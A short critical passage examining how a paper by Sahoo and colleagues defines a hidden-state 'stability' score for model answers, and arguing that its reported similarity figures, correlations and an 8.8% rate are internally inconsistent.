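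Sahoo and colleagues use "stable" in an unusual sense. They run the model twice on the same problem and compare the hidden states at each layer. The stability score is the average cosine similarity, reduced if the similarity varies between layers, and an answer counts as stable at 0.65 or above. This is closer to a restart test than to a measure of convergence. However, an ordinary transformer has no random initial state, so two runs on identical text should give practically identical states. If the runs produced different text, the score partly measures differences in wording.

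The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The average stability score is 0.60, but the paper gives the similarity between individual runs as about 0.96. With an average similarity of 0.96, the formula can't produce a score below about 0.88, and every answer would count as stable. A broader score that includes stability averages 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, yet the paper reports a negative correlation between that score and correctness, which is impossible if right answers have the higher average. The paper attributes the conflict to a classification threshold, but a threshold can't reverse the sign of a correlation computed from the scores themselves. Until someone repeats the measurement, the 8.8% is better read as an example of how such errors could be counted than as an estimate of how often they occur.
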